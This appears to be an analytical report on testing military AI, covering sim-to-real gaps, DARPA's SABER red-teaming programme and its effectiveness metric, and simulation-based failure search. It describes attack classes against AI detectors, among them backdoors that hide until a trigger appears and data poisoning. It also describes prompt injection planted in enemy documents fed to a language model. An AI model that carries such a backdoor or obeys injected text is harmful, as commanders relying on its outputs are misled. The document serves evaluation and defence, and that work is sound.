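*From Abstraction to Reality* (2025), which sets out a vision for DARPA, divides the gap between simulation and reality into perception, planning and control, and calls early attempts to quantify it "still mostly notional". Some recent robotics experiments have measured the gap, mostly in how vehicles move.

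The clearest comparison comes from *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), which tested the same controller on the same indoor circuit both in simulation and on the real robot. A lap took 6.1 seconds in simulation and 6.85 in reality, so the real robot's average speed was 11 per cent lower. The paper also reports an average of 9.8 metres per second on a simulated trail and speeds of 3.0 to 3.8 outdoors. These figures don't measure the gap between simulation and reality because they come from different controllers, and the researchers tuned the one on the real robot for robustness at the expense of speed. Off-road riding at higher speeds, which would interest an army more, remains an unsolved problem.

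The size of the gap between simulation and reality also depends on what is measured. *ASTER* (2026) reports on a small drone that carries a load on a cable through a course. Its top speeds in simulation and reality differed by no more than 6 per cent, but a single loop took 37 per cent longer in reality (1.34 seconds) than in simulation (0.98 seconds). A planner could not rely on the agreement in top speed to estimate arrival times.

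In *TADPO* (2026), an AI controller trained in a simulated forest drove a two-ton off-road vehicle without further training on real images, though the researchers first had to adapt its inputs to the vehicle's sensors. They tested it in a similar forest, with traffic barrels like those in the simulation. The result is good evidence that a controller can transfer from a simulation to a similar real place, but weaker evidence that it would work in sand, snow or a village.

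The main military example is the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI software can fly with a safety pilot on board. In its first AI flights, in December 2022, the software flew against simulated adversaries with simulated weapons. DARPA (2023) reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Shield AI, which develops AI pilots, also acknowledges in *Autonomy for the World* that simulated and real flight do not match exactly. The company has little reason to exaggerate this problem, so the admission is credible. But to decide how far to trust a simulator, testers need to know how large the differences were and in which manoeuvres they occurred.

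The X-62A flights left out much of what makes combat difficult. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the aircraft did not use real-world sensors or face contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. The flights could therefore test how well the AI controls a real jet, but not whether it can find an enemy using a noisy radar. The US Air Force has awarded Raytheon a contract to equip the aircraft with a radar, which could allow later flights to test some of what was left out.

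The X-62A makes it possible to check a simulation quickly. The Air Force Research Laboratory describes flying an AI agent, updating it with the flight data and flying the new version within hours. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that the company's software for evading missiles moved from a simulation engine to an F-16 simulator and then to live flight. Lockheed Martin's engineers matched the simulation to the AI's behaviour in the air. This is a good way to improve a simulator, but the engineers need fresh data from another flight to test each correction.

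### Cyber-defence agents on unfamiliar networks

There is a similar gap for software that defends computer networks. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory runs a programme on AI agents that detect attacks on military networks and repair the damage. Frazer-Nash Consultancy leads the development of the agents and the defence company QinetiQ evaluates them, according to QinetiQ's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*.

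In a demonstration that QinetiQ described in April 2025, three companies trained agents in a simulator called PrimAITE. QinetiQ evaluated them there and moved the best one to PalisAIDE, a more realistic environment. Both environments represented a military communication network with various users and two types of simulated attacker. The evaluators measured how well the users could carry out their missions without an attack, during an attack, and after the agent had intervened. An agent that blocks every suspicious connection might stop an intruder but also cut off a headquarters. The evaluators also ran the agent when there was no attack, to see whether it disrupted the network by itself.

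The move to PalisAIDE exposed gaps caused by differences in how the two environments were configured. QinetiQ concluded that more varied training could make future agents more robust. The result shows the value of testing in a second environment, especially as QinetiQ's side of the programme also supplies the environments in which the agents train. PalisAIDE is not an operational network, so the result does not measure how the agents would perform on one. QinetiQ's account also gives no figures for the loss of performance.

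*ARENA* (2026) proposes a test design for finding out why an agent built on a language model gets worse. Testers can independently vary the attacker, the network, the agent's software and the checks on its compliance with policy. They attribute a failure to one of four causes: the network records events in an unfamiliar format, the agent confuses the machines and users involved, it runs out of permitted queries, or it misreads a policy. For example, an agent that learned one format for event logs can miss the same attack when another network records it differently. A developer might fix that with a translation layer, but an agent that misreads its policy would need a different repair and another round of tests.

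## Red teams for battlefield AI

Most flight tests and simulations sample conditions that planners have listed in advance. A red team acts as an adversary and searches for conditions that make the system fail. Suppose an army could paint its trucks in any of 200 patterns, and a reconnaissance drone's detector fails badly on one of them. A test of ten randomly chosen patterns has a 5 per cent chance of including that one. A red team that sees the detector's confidence drop slightly for one pattern can try similar patterns next, and a capable enemy could do the same.

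Evaluators have to keep the results of such a search separate from the ordinary scores. If a red team hides 60 of 100 trucks from the detector, the drone will not necessarily miss 60 per cent of vehicles on a normal mission, because the team chose hard cases. The figure measures what an opponent of that skill can achieve. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), which announced the agency's SABER programme, says a red team's objective is to improve security by demonstrating the effects of successful attacks and what works for the defenders.

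### How an engagement works

Before the first attack, the red team and the system's owner agree on rules of engagement. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) explains that these rules define the scope, the adversary to imitate, the forbidden actions and the attackers' legal position. For the drone, the rules might ban jamming on frequencies that a nearby airfield uses and let a safety pilot end any flight. The army would also say what it wants afterwards, such as a demonstration or recorded images that engineers can use for repairs.

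The threat model describes the adversary's goals, resources and methods. The drone's adversary might be an infantry company with nets, paint and a day to prepare, which wants to move six trucks along a road unseen, or an intelligence service that has stolen a copy of the detector. Sinha and colleagues advise teams to write the threat model down and choose attacks by weighing the harm each would cause and how likely an enemy would be to use it. They criticise AI red teams for concentrating on the AI model and ignoring easier routes to the same end. A pattern that deceives the detector matters less if the infantry company can drive at night, when the drone does not fly.

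The owner also decides how much access the team gets. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box access. Usage varies, but a white-box team normally has the model file and can calculate how each change to an image affects the result. A gray-box team has part of this knowledge, such as the type of model. A black-box team can only submit images and see the bounding boxes the model returns. A hidden-box team can do neither and has to infer the result from the system's behaviour, for example by watching whether the drone turns back for another look.

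A team with more access will usually find more weaknesses in a week, but an enemy may be unable to exploit some of them. An attack with less access is more realistic, but if it fails, the week may have been too short. A test centre could let one team search with white-box access and then see whether a second team without it can exploit what the first one found. The army should also expect the enemy's access to grow, because someone may be able to copy the detector from a drone that comes down behind enemy lines with its processor intact.

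US cybersecurity tests have a cooperative phase followed by an adversarial one. The developer's engineers first explain the system and help the red team look for weaknesses, then the team acts as the enemy without any help. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a set of slides by the programme's manager, shows both phases during development and again in operational testing.

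In the cooperative week, testers might try fifty camouflage arrangements in front of the drone's camera and note which ones make the detection boxes disappear. In the adversarial week, soldiers would try to get six trucks past scouts who do not know when the attempt will come. Even if the camouflage fools the detector, the scouts might spot the trucks themselves, and the red team would then have failed to defeat the platoon. If the centre skipped the cooperative phase, the soldiers would spend expensive range time finding out which nets work.

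When a red team reports a weakness, Sinha and colleagues expect it to demonstrate the problem and argue fairly for its seriousness, and they expect the system's owner to work with the team on a remedy. A small code change is often enough to fix conventional software, but learned models are harder to repair. Sinha and colleagues point out that more than a decade of research on images altered to deceive classifiers has brought little progress in making classifiers robust. If the drone's developer trained the detector on pictures of the red team's nets, the next set of nets might work just as well.

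*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recommends treating such a weakness as a whole class of attacks and building layers of protection around the model. For the scout drones, these layers might include a thermal camera and a rule to search any stretch of road where a drone has lost a vehicle it was tracking. The retest then needs new nets as well as the old ones. It also needs regression tests because, as the paper notes, a fix can cause new problems.

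### Where an enemy can interfere

The detector is only one of the places an enemy can attack. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian says that earlier work focused too much on the model and too little on the surroundings, sensors, data and communication links. The slides mark eight points of attack between the first training images and the model in use, which fall roughly into five classes:

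| Class of attack | What the attacker affects | Possible result for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The scene in front of the camera | A truck gets no box, or an empty field gets one |
| Data poisoning | The data used for training or retraining | The next version is worse at finding one type of vehicle |
| Backdoor | The training data or the model itself | The detector works normally until a chosen sign appears |
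| Interference with sensors or links | The signal on its way to the detector | Boxes disappear, arrive late or appear in the wrong place |
| Extraction | The secrecy of the model or its training data | Later attacks become easier to prepare |

Testing a detector on held-out images will not reveal a backdoor unless one of the images happens to contain the sign that triggers it, so a detector with a backdoor can still score extremely well. To look for one, the test centre would also have to examine the model and the history of its training data.

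DARPA uses the term "AI kill chain" for a sequence of steps that leads to an AI failure. An attacker might first obtain information about a detector through a computer network and then use that information to design better camouflage. A team of computer-vision specialists could miss the first step, and a team of network specialists could miss the second.

### SABER's plan

Bastian presented SABER to prospective contractors on 12 March 2025 and named four gaps, in people, processes, places and technology. No organisation in the Department of Defense had proper guidelines for certifying, accrediting and employing AI red teams. There were no procedures, grounded in military operations, for building and carrying out a kill chain. The department had no testing ground for attacks that combine physical, cyber and digital methods, and there were no adequate tools. The slides state that operational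 AI red teaming does not exist, whereas DARPA's *SABER*, the programme's web page, refers to a "limited ability" to assess deployed systems.

DARPA is going into the field because researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks under laboratory conditions. DARPA's solicitation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) notes that these researchers often had the model's weights and complete control over its inputs. A printed pattern that works in a laboratory may fail outdoors because of glare, weather or the angle of view. DARPA therefore regards the laboratory results as an upper bound on what such attacks achieve in practice. But that bound applies only to the attacks the laboratories tried, and an enemy who combines several methods might do better.

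Three groups take part. Contractors develop the attack techniques, and one of them combines the techniques into a common toolkit. "Blue teams" provide existing AI-enabled vehicles and drones. A government team, which may include national laboratories and other research centres, plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and evaluates the results. DARPA acknowledges that its main measure most directly reflects this team's performance, so the team will in effect be evaluating itself.

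The first exercise uses an uncrewed ground vehicle that must drive across terrain to a goal. The red team tries to lower its average speed by degrading its perception. If the vehicle misjudges what is in front of it, its planning software may choose a slower route. The second exercise uses a rotor drone on reconnaissance or strike missions. Its developers are adding AI so that it can continue its mission when an enemy jams its link to the operator. The red team tries to lower the share of missions that succeed, and may attack the link first to make the drone rely on its AI.

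Each exercise lasts nine months and has four experiments of at least seven days each, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first experiment the team uses only existing techniques, which sets a baseline. DARPA expects the team's measured effectiveness to exceed that baseline by 10 per cent in the second experiment, 20 per cent in the third and 40 per cent in the fourth.

According to the solicitation, the team will receive no passwords, model weights or ready-made backdoors beforehand. According to the later FAQ, the exercises will cover all four levels of access, which would help to show how much each level helps an attacker. The FAQ also does not guarantee that a blue team will retrain its model on data the red team has poisoned. This is realistic, because an enemy can tamper with a database that the developer never uses again.

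SABER covers only attacks that work through the AI. The team may break into a computer to alter the model that guides the steering, but it may not take over the steering directly. This rule keeps the experiments focused on what is new, but a vehicle could withstand every SABER attack and still have an unprotected steering controller that a real enemy could exploit.

The design makes it hard to test the programme's claim that a red team with the new tools will be more effective than one without them. The same red team will attack one type of vehicle for nine months, so it should improve through practice alone. Comparing it with a second team of similar skill, limited to the old tools, would show how much of the gain comes from the new ones. The blue teams will also receive feedback, and if they repair their systems between experiments, the red team's measured effectiveness could fall even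 though the team has improved.

The other claim is that attack procedures developed on the two systems should carry over to new ones. Bastian calls the choice of systems a design-of-experiments approach because the two differ in viewpoint, lighting, sensors, movement and the directions from which an attack can come. But because all five differ at once, if an attack works on the vehicle and fails on the drone, the experiments will not show which difference was responsible.

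### Contracts and results so far

At least three companies have won SABER contracts, worth about $12.6 million in total. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of the official notice, records an award of $3,888,370 to BAE Systems on 1 February 2026. Lockheed Martin's contract is worth up to $4,699,075 and runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), which lists 51 bids. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical-world attacks and take part in field tests. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February that DARPA might award more contracts.

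DARPA does not appear to have published any results. If February 2026 was the first month of the 24-month schedule, the ground vehicle exercise began in June, and three of its four experiments should have taken place by the end of November. The drone exercise would run from March to November 2027. Some of the work is secret and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish, so the lack of published results is weak evidence about how the experiments have gone.

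### What SABER's measure rewards

DARPA calls its measure AI red team effectiveness, R:

R = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the system's performance under attack (N) divided by its performance without an attack (B). T is the time needed to generate and deliver the attack and C is its cost, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights θP, θT and θC add up to 1 and set how much each part counts. A small P means heavy damage, so R is high when an attack is damaging, quick and cheap.

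Suppose the ground vehicle normally averages 10 kilometres an hour and slows to 6 under attack, so P is 0.6. If T is 0.5, C is 0.4 and the weights are equal, the denominator is (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.5, and R is 2.0. If a better attack slows the vehicle to 4 kilometres an hour, P falls to 0.4 and R rises to about 2.3.

If 2.0 is the baseline, the target for the last experiment is 2.8. The team could reach it by slowing the vehicle to about 1.7 kilometres an hour while keeping time and cost the same, or by leaving the vehicle at 6 kilometres an hour and cutting both time and cost by almost half. Both are improvements for an attacker, but they would mean different things to the vehicle's users, so the report on an experiment should give P, T and C separately.

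The formula also gives an odd result for an "attack" that takes no time, costs nothing and has no effect. With P = 1, T = 0, C = 0 and equal weights, its R is 3.0, which is above the target. Bastian's slides sketch a boundary around the feasible combinations but put no numbers on it. Requiring a minimum level of damage would solve the problem.

The drone exercise has a more basic difficulty. The slides define N as performance under attack, but their table for this exercise gives N as the mission failure rate. The next example compares the two readings for a drone that completes 80 per cent of its missions when nobody attacks it, with T, C and the weights as before:

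| | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Missions that succeed under attack | 70% | 20% |
| Missions that fail under attack | 30% | 80% |
| P if N is the success rate | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| R if N is the success rate | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| P if N is the failure rate | 0.375 | 1.0 |
| R if N is the failure rate | 2.4 | 1.6 |

If N is the failure rate, P rises as the attack gets stronger, so the weak attack gets the better score. P could also reach 1.25 if every mission failed, although DARPA's solicitation, dated the same day as the slides, says that P lies between zero and one. The solicitation defines P as attacked performance divided by unattacked performance. Performance here corresponds to the success rate, which gives sensible results. The slides probably list the failure rate, which the red team wants to increase, by mistake.

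Bastian also describes 1/R as a proxy for operational security risk, but it moves in the wrong direction. In the vehicle example, 1/R is 0.50 for the first attack and 0.43 for the more damaging one, so it falls when the red team finds a better attack. 1/R behaves more like a measure of how well the system resists the red team.

R at least moves in the right direction, but it would still be a poor measure of risk because it leaves out how likely an enemy is to attempt the attack and how serious a failure would be. A supply vehicle that arrives late and a strike drone that fails to reach its target could have the same P. R also depends on the team's skill. If it rises by 40 per cent over nine months against an unchanged vehicle, the testers have learned more, but the vehicle has not become more vulnerable. DARPA will also set the scaling of T and C separately for each exercise and may change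 the weights, so a score for the vehicle cannot be compared directly with one for the drone.

### Language models in military use

SABER excludes language models. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry's red teams were already working on generative AI but not on the older kinds of machine learning used in battlefield systems. This is a reasonable division of labour for a small programme, but commercial tests of a chatbot leave out much of what matters to a military headquarters.

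Suppose a brigade staff uses a language model to summarise scouts' reports, intercepted messages and captured documents. The enemy wrote some of that material and could have planted text in it that the model treats as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. A red team could give one group of officers summaries of clean documents and another group summaries of documents it had tampered with, and compare the orders they write. A misleading summary that every officer notices is a smaller problem than a subtle omission that leads them to send a company to the wrong bridge.

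Sinha and colleagues report a related criticism of research on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce content that its rules forbid. Researchers often count successful attempts without checking whether an attacker could have found the same content with a web search. A threat model for a military system should specify who the attacker is, because a soldier with a legitimate account, an intruder on the network and an enemy who can only plant documents have very different opportunities.

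Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing of language models is limited to English. If a model will be used to read intercepted Russian or Arabic messages, its red team needs members who can write convincing messages in those languages.

Models that can take actions give attackers more openings. The US Army's Project Griffin is meant to produce AI agents that read data from network sensors and carry out defensive actions automatically. In *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, Lawrence (2026) quotes an Army official who worried that vulnerable agents would leave the network more exposed than before. A red team would therefore have to examine what an agent is allowed to do, as well as what it can be tricked into writing.

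Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so testers need to repeat each attack. If an attack works once in twenty tries on average, ten tries will all fail about 60 per cent of the time.

### Is AI red teaming a branch of cyber red teaming?

Sinha and colleagues, most of whom work at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that AI red teams and cyber red teams should merge. Their main reason is that attackers take the easiest route, whether through the AI or the ordinary software around it. Cyber red teams also have decades of practice with rules of engagement, threat models, tools and the orderly disclosure of weaknesses. The paper cites a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. All of the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, while none of the cyber papers did. The AI papers left out stages such as preparation and scanning.

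The review is good evidence that the two research communities work separately, but weaker evidence about what red teams do, because many never publish. The way reviewers sorted the papers may also explain part of the contrast, since they would tend to classify a paper about attacking a model as AI red teaming.

Opponents of a merger hold that AI differs in kind from other software, and that borrowed procedures could impose the wrong structure while the field is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that cyber teams adapted to the internet and cloud services, and already deal with some flaws that nobody can fully repair, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors.

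Majumdar and colleagues want red teaming to include attacks on a system but also to help an organisation question its own assumptions. They trace the practice to 19th-century Prussian war games, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Their red team would include lawyers, managers and specialists in the field of use, and would work from the first idea for a system to its retirement. For the drone, it might ask at the start whether the scouts need a detector at all, and later whether they have begun to ignore it because of false alarms. They also want to learn from cybersecurity, but concede that its methods may not transfer fully to systems whose behaviour is probabilistic and depends on the people around them.

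Both papers object to testing the model alone, so they disagree less than they first appear to. For a test centre, the cyber approach is the better basis for a contract because it sets tasks with a clear result, such as "Get six trucks past the platoon using materials that an infantry company carries". A task like "question the assumptions behind the drone" could go on indefinitely. Someone still needs to be responsible for the wider questions, but some of them belong to the people who define the mission and to the operational testers who watch soldiers use the drone. If all of this counts as red teaming, an army that has mostly held workshops may believe that it has tested the drone against an enemy.

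### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists in the version tested, for an attacker with the access the team had. Testers first have to rule out chance. If the detector misses 12 of 20 trucks under a new net, they need to know how many it misses without the net in the same light. If it misses 11, the test provides very little evidence that the net works.

A failed attack shows only that the team, with its time, access and ideas, did not find a weakness. Even if the same attack fails in 20 independent attempts, a true success rate of up to about 14 per cent is still compatible with the result at the 95 per cent confidence level. The 20 failures set no limit on the success rate of an attack that nobody tried.

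A red team's failure to find a serious weakness should reassure an army more if the team is good at finding them. Suppose evaluators think there is a 50 per cent chance that the detector has a serious weakness, and that the team would find it in a week half the time. If the team finds nothing that week, the probability of a weakness falls to 33 per cent. If the team would find it only one time in ten, the probability falls only to 47 per cent.

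A test centre could estimate the team's ability by asking it to attack several versions of the detector, some with weaknesses the centre has planted. If the team finds only three of ten planted weaknesses, its failure to break the real detector is weak evidence that the detector is secure. The estimate will be too high if planted weaknesses are easier to find than natural ones.

A red team's report should describe failed attacks as carefully as successful ones. For example, it could state that four people with black-box access to version three of a drone's detector tried 14 kinds of camouflage over seven days in dry weather, without success. Stating only that the red team could not defeat the detector would encourage a commander to rely on it too much. With the details, evaluators could limit the claim in the assurance case to enemies with similar means. They should also revisit the claim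 if the drone stays in service for long, because an enemy who sees it overhead every day will have far more than seven days to experiment.

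## Using simulation to search for failures and estimate their rate

A red team on a range can try perhaps a few dozen ideas in a week, while an algorithm connected to a simulator can simulate thousands of missions overnight, keep those that came closest to failure and make them slightly harder. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez et al., 2026), a white paper from the Munich research institute fortiss, argues that defence needs such automated search because people cannot write enough scenarios by hand.

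After the search, engineers group the simulated failures by cause, and the test centre repeats a sample of them with the real drone. Engineers use the live results to repair the detector and correct the simulator, and then the search begins again. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook quotes a similar recommendation from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, to simulate thousands of cases and then use live tests to check that the real system behaves the same way in the corner cases.

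A simulation campaign can show that a system can fail, how it is most likely to fail, or how often it will fail. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate tasks. A single failed flight is enough to show that a drone can fail. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure, and importance sampling estimates the failure rate.

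### Adaptive stress testing

Suppose the reconnaissance drone has two minutes to spot three trucks on a simulated farm road, and a flight counts as a failure if the detector never marks any of them. Adaptive stress testing would then work as follows:

1. Engineers list the disturbances, meaning everything in the simulation that varies by chance, such as gusts, cloud, image noise and the trucks' speed. They give each possible value a probability.
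2. At every simulated second, a learning algorithm picks a value for each disturbance, and the simulator moves the drone and the trucks forward.
3. The algorithm receives the logarithm of each pick's probability as a score, so unlikely picks cost more than likely ones.
4. If the flight ends in failure, the algorithm pays no further penalty. If the detector did mark a truck, the algorithm loses points according to how far the flight was from failure, for example the number of seconds for which a box was on the screen.
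5. The algorithm repeats the flight many times and gradually favours the picks that led to high scores.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure gets the best score. A single violent gust with a probability of 1 in 100,000 scores −11.5. Suppose that a passing cloud, a mild gust and a truck slowing down under a tree would together also hide the column. If these events are independent and each has a probability of 1 in 10, their combined probability is 1 in 1,000 and their score is −6.9. The algorithm would rank this combination, which an engineer might never have thought to test, above the violent gust because it is a hundred times more likely.

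The best-documented experiment comes from civil aviation. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) tested a prototype of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They had only a compiled copy of the program and could not see its internal state, so their algorithm chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. These seeds determine every chance event, so reusing them replays an encounter exactly.

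From 100 starting positions with two aircraft, the search found 18 encounters that ended in a near mid-air collision, defined as the aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing time. For the other 82 encounters, the researchers could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed one.

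The 18 per cent figure describes the results of the search and does not estimate the danger to passengers. A separate analysis of a later version of ACAS X used nearly six million encounters from the same model of US air traffic, and about 1.7 in 10,000 ended in a near collision.

Lee and colleagues sorted the failures by hand. In several, the two aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to the first instruction. In another test, with three aircraft, some near collisions occurred because the aircraft coordinated in pairs and all three received the same instruction. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it, which is good evidence that the search can find real design errors.

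The method can also compare two versions of a system. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor in parallel and rewarded the algorithm when only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had a near collision and 39 on which only the older system did. A test centre could search the same way for flights on which version four of the drone's detector fails and version three succeeds. Ordinary regression tests would miss any such flight that was not already in the test set.

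Later researchers improved the search and applied it to other vehicles. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than the earlier tree search did, and found them more efficiently. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) used the method on software that predicts an aircraft's path.

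In their November 2026 ship study, Sitorus and colleagues trained an algorithm to steer several ships towards one whose collision-avoidance software was under test. The algorithm worked across different encounters, and the researchers could make it effective again after replacing the software with another version. This would help in testing a detector that changes every few months, because testers would not have to train the search algorithm from scratch each time.

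The most likely single path to failure may not belong to the most common kind of failure. Suppose the drone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing the column in one particular way, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing it in each of 500 slightly different ways under trees. Adaptive stress testing would return the first path, although failures under trees are 50 times as common in total.

### Grouping failures and repeating them live

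A search may produce hundreds of failing flights, many of them nearly identical. Engineers can look for the cause by rerunning a flight with one disturbance removed. If the detector finds the trucks once the gust is gone, the gust contributed to the failure.

*AutonomyLens* (2026) proposes automating part of this work for drones. In its example, a search-and-rescue drone loses its target near dense foliage during gusts and poor satellite navigation. The software would suggest follow-up tests with stronger gusts, a different target path or an earlier loss of navigation, and developers would review each suggestion. The paper warns that without a good rule for choosing the next test, the process could become expensive and never converge. So far this is a design, and the example is an illustration rather than a trial.

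The centre then selects flights to repeat outdoors. It should include some that succeeded in simulation, because repeating only the failures can expose the simulator's false alarms but not the failures it missed. The results of such a sample might look like this:

| Result and condition in simulation | Simulated flights | Live repeats | Live failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed, trucks under trees in low sun | 130 | 12 | 9 |
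| Failed, gust tilts the camera | 70 | 12 | 7 |
| Failed, distant trucks in light rain | 40 | 12 | 0 |
| Succeeded, chosen at random | 5,000 | 24 | 3 |

The failures under trees and in gusts justify repairs to the drone. The failures in rain may exist only in the simulator, although 12 successful repeats are compatible with a live failure rate of up to about 22 per cent. Engineers might compare the images and find that the renderer draws raindrops too large.

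The three failures among the flights expected to succeed may be the most useful results. If recordings show that the drone's processor slowed in the heat, engineers can add this effect to the simulator and search again for failures.

A live flight cannot match a simulated flight second by second. Testers can choose the sun's height and the distance between the trucks, but they have to wait for a gust or imitate it by tilting the camera. They should therefore rerun the live flight in the simulator under the conditions they recorded outdoors.

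Some failures, such as a drone flying into a tree, are dangerous to repeat in a test. For such tests, the Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook recommends runtime assurance, in which separate software monitors the AI and takes control before it crosses a safety limit.

Testers can also start with a real flight. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) describes an earlier tool, Surrealist, that reproduces real drone tests in simulation and then generates harder versions. Engineers can therefore compare the simulator with at least one real flight before they rely on its predictions for the harder versions.

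Planners would benefit from knowing what share of simulated failures usually recurs in live tests. Sofia and colleagues say continuous testing still needs a way to determine which failures are likely to transfer. For now, a centre has to measure the share for its own drone and simulator, separately for each group.

### Importance sampling

In ordinary sampling, each condition appears in the simulation as often as it does in use. This is wasteful when failures are rare. If a drone fails in 1 of 10,000 missions, there is a 37 per cent chance that 10,000 simulated missions will contain no failure.

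Importance sampling tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes the two steps. Testers draw conditions from a "proposal distribution" that makes failures more common, and they weight each failure to recover an unbiased estimate of the real rate:

estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ wᵢfᵢ, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

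N is the number of simulated missions, and fᵢ is 1 if mission i fails and 0 if it succeeds. The weight wᵢ is the probability p of that mission's conditions in actual use, divided by their probability q in the test.

Suppose low sun reflects off a wet road in 0.1 per cent of the drone's missions. The drone misses the column in 10 per cent of those missions and never fails in the others. If testers simulate the condition 1,000 times, they should see about 100 failures. The condition has a probability of 0.001 in use and 1 in the test, so they give each failure a weight of 0.001. The estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000 missions.

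With 100 failures, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 19 per cent of the estimate, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2 failures per 10,000 missions. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.1 million runs for similar precision. Only about 1,100 of these would include the wet road and low sun, and about 110 would end in failure.

The saving depends on the drone never failing outside the dangerous condition, which testers have to check. They could simulate 2,000 missions, half with the dangerous condition and half without. Each failure in the dangerous half has a weight of 0.002, and the estimate is still 1 in 10,000. But a failure in the other half has a weight of almost 2, because those missions are almost twice as common in use as in the test. One such failure would raise the estimate to 11 in 10,000.

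The testers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate elsewhere is below 1 in 10,000. That is far fewer than 1.1 million runs, but many more than the first 1,000. Even after that many runs without a failure, the overall rate could be almost double the original estimate.

A wrong frequency does more damage. If the wet road and low sun actually occur in 1 per cent of missions, the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and the estimate is ten times too low. More runs would not correct this, just as they would not correct a systematic error in a simulator.

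An estimated failure rate can depend heavily on the conditions simulated. Lee and colleagues reproduce results for one version of ACAS X on three sets of simulated encounters. The rate of near collisions ranged from about 1.7 in 10,000 to 1.9 in 100, more than a hundredfold difference. The software was the same, so the difference presumably came from the encounters, and the rates are hard to interpret without a description of them.

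Live flights can check the drone's simulated failure rate over wet roads in low sun. If testers fly 100 real missions in those conditions and see ten failures, the simulated rate of 10 per cent is plausible, with a margin of about six percentage points. If they see 20, they should roughly double the overall failure estimate. The flights cannot show how often those conditions occur in use, so testers have to estimate that from sources such as weather records and flight logs.

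In the example, the testers already know the one dangerous condition. In a realistic simulator, an algorithm has to discover where failures are common, which requires many examples of failure, according to the 2020 survey. The failures found by adaptive stress testing could provide a starting point. But if that search found only failures under trees, the new samples might concentrate there too, and the estimate would omit the other causes. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) addresses this by training and combining several sampling strategies, so that the samples can cover different kinds of failure.

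Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of computationally demanding runs. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) fits an approximation that takes little computation to a small number of runs of the real system, then does the importance sampling on the approximation. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) adapts the sampling to the system's state at each step. On four test systems, its estimates were more accurate than those from ordinary sampling and from earlier forms of importance sampling.

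*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds a mathematical guarantee about how close an estimate from a limited number of samples is likely to be to the true probability. This would help a test centre that can do only a few thousand runs. The guarantee covers errors from unlucky samples, but not errors from wrong assumptions in the simulation, such as how often roads are wet.

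### Errors in the simulator

An algorithm that searches for failures will also find mistakes in the simulator, because a mistake that makes the drone fail gets the same score as a real fault. Finding these mistakes can help developers improve the simulator. OptTek's *Stress Testing to Harden Simulation Models and Uncover “Brittle” Behavior* reports that the company's search software found physically impossible jumps in a simulated interceptor's behaviour, and that the developers then corrected the model. OptTek sells the software and gives no figures, but the account is plausible.

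A failure can also be much rarer in reality than in simulation. Lee and colleagues found near collisions in which one aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another. Real pilots would do this even less often than the model predicted, because ACAS X warns them about nearby traffic in advance and the simulator left out the effect of those warnings.

A second simulator can help testers decide which failures to repeat first. A failure that occurs in two separately built simulators is less likely to be caused by a programming error in one of them, though both may omit the same feature of the real world. Sofia and colleagues report that fortiss has combined simulators to narrow the gap between simulation and reality.

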